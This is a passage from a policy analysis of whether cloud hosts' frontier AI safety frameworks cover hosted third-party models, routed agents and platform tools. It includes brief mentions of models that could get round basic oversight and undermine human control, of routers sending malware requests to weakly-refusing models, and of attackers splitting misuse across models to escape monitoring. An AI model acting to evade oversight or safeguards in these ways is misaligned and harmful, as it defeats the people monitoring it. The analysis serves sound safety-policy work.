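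The state laws may also discourage companies from promising more. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If Microsoft's framework promised to screen every powerful model on Foundry, missing one could be a violation. The penalty might not apply, since the laws require a framework only for the developer's own frontier models, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against taking the risk. Microsoft could avoid the problem by putting any promise about hosted models in a separate document.

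## Seven agents tested for coverage, and whether the gap matters

The law mostly leaves tests for severe risks to developers, so what anyone has checked depends largely on which model a builder chooses. The table applies the four coverage questions to seven agents. The host's framework doesn't require an assessment of the finished agent in any of these cases, so the second column describes the underlying model.

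| Agent | Does the host's framework cover the model? | Main rule that does apply | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agent on a Microsoft model | Yes, if frontier laws apply to the model; probably not if it is small | Microsoft's framework, or its Responsible AI Standard for a small model | Outsiders may not know how much compute Microsoft used |
| Copilot Studio agent on Claude | Probably not, because Microsoft only hosts it | Anthropic's safety policy; Microsoft's Standard for Copilot Studio itself | Anthropic tested Claude before the builder chose any tools |
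| Bedrock agent on Ergo | Probably, because Amazon developed it and sells it as a frontier model | Amazon's framework | No sign of a published assessment at release; Amazon stores no prompts or answers |
| Bedrock agent on an OpenAI cyber model | No, because OpenAI developed it | OpenAI's framework and its vetting of customers | Unclear who would notice misuse of an approved account |
| Google Cloud agent on Gemini | Yes, if the model is near the top of Google's range | Google's framework | A new version or tool may not lead to a full assessment |
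| Agent on a hosted open-weight model whose developer has no framework | No, because the host did not develop it | The host's terms of use and abuse detection | Perhaps nobody has measured its dangerous abilities |
| Agent that routes requests among several firms' models | Only when a request reaches one of the host's own frontier models | A different developer's rules for each request | Nobody has to assess the combination |

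The host did not train Claude, the OpenAI cyber model or the open-weight model, so knowing who developed the model is enough to settle those three cases. For Ergo, Gemini and Microsoft's own models, the builder also has to find out whether the model counts as a frontier model and what tools the evaluators gave it. All three frameworks are weak on what happens after deployment, since a builder's ordinary work would not normally trigger a new test.

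### Details that change the answer

Microsoft launched seven in-house models in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog. One of them, MAI-Code-1-Flash, has 5 billion parameters. To reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations with a model of that size, Microsoft would have needed about 330 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^9) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens.

That is at least eight times as many as developers of much larger models have reported using, so Microsoft's framework almost certainly does not require it to screen this model. The Responsible AI Standard would still apply.

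MAI-Thinking-1 is harder to judge. Digital Applied reports Microsoft's figure of 97 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but that score gives little idea of whether the model would qualify for the deeper assessment. Microsoft screens models only on benchmarks where the best ones typically score below 70 per cent, presumably because an easier test can't separate a strong model from a stronger one.

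Ergo is weakest on monitoring. Business Standard reports that it runs on Bedrock with zero data retention and that Amazon's operators have no access to what customers send. The freight company would welcome this, since its invoices contain carriers' bank details, but it leaves Amazon with no stored prompts to search for slow or scattered misuse. AWS therefore keeps more evidence of misuse for Claude Fable, whose traffic Anthropic requires it to store, than for Amazon's own model. Amazon could argue that this gap matters less because Ergo is less capable, or because attackers can download it anyway.

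One advantage of a Gemini agent is that Google may reassess the underlying model even if there is no new version. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower than its critical levels. A model reaches one of them when Google can't rule out that it could get round basic oversight and significantly undermine human control. From then on, Google periodically reassesses the risk that the model will act against its developer's intentions, but it doesn't specify how often.

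For an open-weight model, the builder first has to find out whether the developer has a framework. In December 2025, METR listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, were not on the list, though they may have published frameworks since.

A framework may also lack the parts that matter most here. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and a stated intention to bring out a model's full abilities in seven. The frameworks from Cohere and NVIDIA, whose models Microsoft added to Foundry in November 2025, had neither. A builder who uses one of their models can't assume that its developer tested it against a threshold for severe risk.

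Routing can change the answer within a single conversation. Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which AWS introduced in December 2026, has a smart routing feature that chooses a model based on how hard the question is, according to ETV Bharat. If the freight company allowed models from several firms, a cheap one might read an invoice and Claude might draft the letter disputing it.

A router that chooses a model by how difficult a request is may not account for how dangerous it is. It could send a request for easily written malware to a cheap model with weak refusals, even if a stronger model in the same pool would have refused. The builder should assume that a routed agent has at least the capabilities of the strongest model it can reach, but only the safeguards of the weakest. Administrators can control which models each team uses, so the simplest remedy is to allow fewer models.

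### Common misreadings

Builders can easily mistake other kinds of assurance for a test of dangerous ability.

- An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a company manages AI, not what a model can do.
- A content filter blocks some of a model's answers. The model behind it may still have the ability that the filter hides.
- Passing a frontier assessment does not mean that a model is harmless. Microsoft can release a model rated "medium" for weapons risk, which is one that gives some help to an expert developing a known threat.
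- Approval to use one of OpenAI's cyber models is a judgement about the customer. OpenAI has not tested the agent that the customer goes on to build.

### Whether tools and groups of agents add dangerous ability

Developers would have little reason to extend their frameworks to platforms if their tests already captured everything a model could do as part of an agent. Published evidence suggests that tools affect what a model can do, but it rarely measures how much.

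METR's comparison of frameworks cites two of OpenAI's findings on biological weapons. OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. Deep research, a 2025 agent that searches the web and writes long reports, came close to giving novices meaningful help before OpenAI added safeguards. Web access may explain part of the difference, but deep research also used a newer model, so these findings don't show how much the tools contributed.

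OpenAI includes tools in its definition of Critical, the worst level of biological and chemical risk. In the version METR quotes, a model can reach this level if someone can connect it to "tools and equipment" and it then completes the whole process of making a threat without human help. A developer could not rule this out by testing only the model's written answers.

Google similarly expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It gives this as a reason not to demand the most expensive protection for a model's weights, since a thief would get only part of the system. But if Google is right, testing one model on its own could underestimate how much a company could speed up its research with many models.

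Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) gave Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite a machine full of hacking tools, and it still did not reach the cyber threshold. Good tools evidently don't make every model dangerous. But the evaluators used different tasks for the practice networks and the capture-the-flag challenges, so the results don't show how much the tools helped.

There is less evidence on groups of agents. Amazon's earlier simulation with several copies of Nova Premier produced many flags for questionable behaviour, but the published rates compare two models rather than a group with a single agent. Microsoft's provision for multi-agent tests is a sensible precaution, but not evidence that groups are usually more dangerous.

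Microsoft's autonomy scale suggests one way a platform could matter. A model rates "medium" if it can complete software tasks that take a person a few hours but needs help with complex errors. It rates "high" if it can do several days' work across a range of tasks and correct complex errors itself. If a platform saves the model's progress, detects failed steps and sends them to a second agent to retry, the model might manage work it could not finish alone, even without retraining.

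Fine-tuning can have a large effect on a narrow task. Microsoft advertises a service for tuning its models, and claims that AT&T's version analyses 5G networks better than GPT-6.1 Sol and is 50 times cheaper. This is marketing, and the use is harmless. But if the claim is accurate, a customer with the right data can tune a model to outperform a much more expensive one in one field, and might do so without triggering a rule based on the amount of training compute.

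A host can also supply information that the model lacks. In December 2026, OpenAI announced a connection between its Daybreak programme and AWS Continuum, a service that uses a customer's network paths and access permissions to work out which vulnerabilities an attacker could actually exploit. This should help the freight company's IT department fix the worst weaknesses first, but it could also help someone who stole the department's account. The companies had not yet built the connection when OpenAI announced it, so OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Cyber may not reflect it.

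### The case for leaving hosting out

None of the three companies explains in its framework why it leaves out models that it only hosts, so a reader has to reconstruct much of the argument.

The developer is in the best position to test a model because it can run tests during training, remove the model's refusals and retrain it to be as dangerous as possible. A host can do little of this to a proprietary model without the developer's permission.

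Supporters of wider coverage can reply that assessors often work with less access. Microsoft's framework lets outside evaluators test a model through its programming interface or review tests Microsoft has already run. METR based its view of Nova 2.0 Lite's research ability mainly on Amazon's transcripts and scores. The objection does not apply to open-weight models, because the host already has the weights.

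Duplication is a more serious problem. Nearly 800 people took part in the weapons study of Nova 2.0 Lite. If all three hosts ran a study of that size on the same Claude model, they would need about 2,400 people to investigate a risk that Anthropic had already assessed. They would also create three more collections of sensitive material about weapons. Shared responsibility could make testing worse if Anthropic did less because it expected AWS to catch whatever it missed.

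Hosts could avoid most of this cost by reading the developer's results and testing only what their own platforms add. Rechecking the model is sometimes worthwhile, as when Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. The host and developer would need to agree in writing who tests what, or each might leave the same test to the other.

Another argument is that most harm from agents depends on how people use them. Microsoft says that the wider set of risks outside its framework is "heavily shaped by use case and deployment context", and it manages them through its general AI programme. The industry body to which all three cloud companies belong also has reasons for keeping frameworks narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes them as especially valuable for risks with four features:

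- the model adds risk beyond that of existing tools;
- the harm could be severe and widespread;
- there is a credible way for it to happen;
- it could be sudden or irreversible.

This is a good reason to leave out the invoice agent, because even a week of cancelled payments would not be a catastrophe on the scale the Forum has in mind. But it is a poor reason to leave out the IT department's network-scanning agent, which might have all four features if its model were good enough at hacking. The tools are also part of the context in which people use a model, and the host supplies many of them.

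Hosting can make an open-weight model cheaper to use, which weakens an argument that opponents of wider coverage could make: that hosting such a model makes little difference because anyone can download it. Business Standard reports that Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock. At those rates, sending Ergo 100 million tokens and receiving 100 million back would cost $400, whereas running a private copy takes at least four expensive processors.

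A Bedrock customer needs an account and is subject to automated abuse checks, while nobody watches a private server. Refusing to host a model could push the most careful attackers towards private copies. Hosting probably helps attackers with little money or skill more than it helps well-funded groups.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing each decision with what is already available can also lead to "risk creep", in which risk rises by small steps that each look acceptable. Each host could justify listing a dangerous model by pointing out that the other two already offer it.

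### The case for covering hosted models

Amazon's launch material for Ergo contains some unintended evidence for covering hosted models. Amazon ran its internal coding test on twelve models from other firms to compare them with Ergo. A host can evidently screen other companies' models for general ability when it has a commercial reason to. Some of the results would also justify a closer look.

| Test, run by Amazon | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
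|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering | 77.9 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, for command-line tasks | 63.3 | 58.3 |
| Amazon's internal coding test | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's test of very long tasks | 13.1 | 44.9 |

OpenAI rates Astra as a Critical cyber risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from a company not on METR's list, scored higher than Astra on command-line work. It was far behind on science and very long tasks, and none of these tests measures hacking, so Kimi may be much less dangerous. Still, if Amazon had trained a model with these scores, its framework would very likely have required cyber tests before release. The framework doesn't require those tests for the models from the Kimi family that AWS already hosts.

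A host also chooses which models to list. Few of the models in a catalogue of 11,000 would need a detailed assessment, although the usual objection is that nobody could assess them all. Most are small, old or specialised, and a quick benchmark would rule them out. Crowell & Moring cited projections that about 30 models would be above California's compute threshold by 2027. Some dangerous models may be below that threshold, but the number that need a detailed assessment is probably in the tens.

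Developers can reply that they already test with tools, and that a good test makes the host's particular tools unimportant. This is often true of simple connectors but less convincing for features that let a model work longer. OpenAI says that Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI, which is in public preview, helps teams build agents that "maintain context across longer tasks". The two companies also send joint teams of engineers to work inside customers' systems. On those projects, AWS can hardly claim that it can't know what tools the agent will have.

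The argument from visibility is sound in principle but weak in practice. If an attacker used Claude to study a target's network and an open-weight model to write the malware, both running on AWS, Anthropic might learn of the first step at most. AWS would have handled both, but it may have promised the customer not to keep the traffic. Microsoft acknowledges in its framework that it has to weigh safety against legal and privacy considerations when it monitors its own models. To use its wider view, a host would have to offer its customers less confidentiality.

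These arguments support a limited duty for the host, focused on strong models that nobody has assessed and tools the developer could not have tested. They don't justify a full second assessment of every hosted model.

### What an extended framework would contain

An extended framework would need an admission test, tests with the platform's own tools, and a way to connect incidents involving different developers' models. The three companies already do much of this work for their own models, so they could adapt their existing procedures.

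The admission test could work like this:

1. The host runs general benchmarks on every new model that is large or unusually capable for its size. A model well behind the frontier goes straight into the catalogue.
2. For a model near the frontier, the host asks the developer which version it tested, in which risk domains, with what tools, and whether filters were off. If the answers are adequate, the host accepts them.
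3. If there are no results, or an important domain is missing, the host commissions the missing tests. Open-weight models without a developer's framework come first.
4. The host lists the model, lists it with conditions, or refuses it. Conditions might include identity checks, filters that builders can't remove, or 30 days of records.
5. The host publishes its decision and a summary of the evidence, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

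Someone senior should make the decision in the fourth step. Amazon already sends any result above a threshold to the head of the model's development team, the chief security officer and its lawyers, and senior leaders then decide whether to launch. A hosted model has no internal development team, so the chief security officer would be the natural person to lead.

The host has a conflict of interest because it also sells its own models. Amazon could fail Kimi to leave Ergo with one fewer competitor, or pass a popular model because customers were asking for it. Applying the same standard to first-party models and having an outside evaluator check close decisions would help. Microsoft's framework has a similar safeguard: staff independent of the development team decide when to bring in outside experts. The joint board through which Microsoft and OpenAI once reviewed GPT-4 is a precedent for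 sharing the evidence, though such close partners had less reason to distrust each other.

Testing a model with the platform's tools would measure how much the host has added to the developer's result. Suppose the host starts a detailed review when a model solves 30 of 100 hacking challenges, and a developer reports that its model solved 20. The host then runs the same challenges with its own code environment, memory and sub-agents, and the model solves 35. The platform's tools have raised the score by 15, enough to trigger a review, without any change to the model's weights.

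The host would repeat this test when it launched a feature likely to make agents more capable, such as longer running times or a security scanner. It could limit the test to the few strongest models in each risk domain. A new permission to cancel payments would not require a repeat. For a router, the host would need to test the whole pool of models, because one model might do the part of a task that another refuses.

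The host would still know nothing about a tool that a customer had written privately. The best it could do is use tools at least as good as most customers have, and leave a margin below the threshold for customers with better ones.

Parts of a shared incident system already exist. Amazon has promised to share threat patterns with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Microsoft is working with outside groups, including OpenTelemetry, on ways to observe what agents do, according to IT Brief UK. A common format for records of agents' actions would make it easier to follow an agent that moves between models.

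The missing part is a duty to connect warnings across models. When a classifier flagged an account on one model, the host could check for recent flags on every other model the account had used, and warn the developers concerned. To protect confidentiality, it could store only the account, the time and the type of concern. This would catch an attacker who set off minor alarms on three different models, but not one whose requests all looked harmless. To catch that attacker, the host would probably have to make temporary storage of prompts a condition of using the most capable models, whether or not the developer asked for it. Those models would include Ergo if its tests showed it was dangerous enough.
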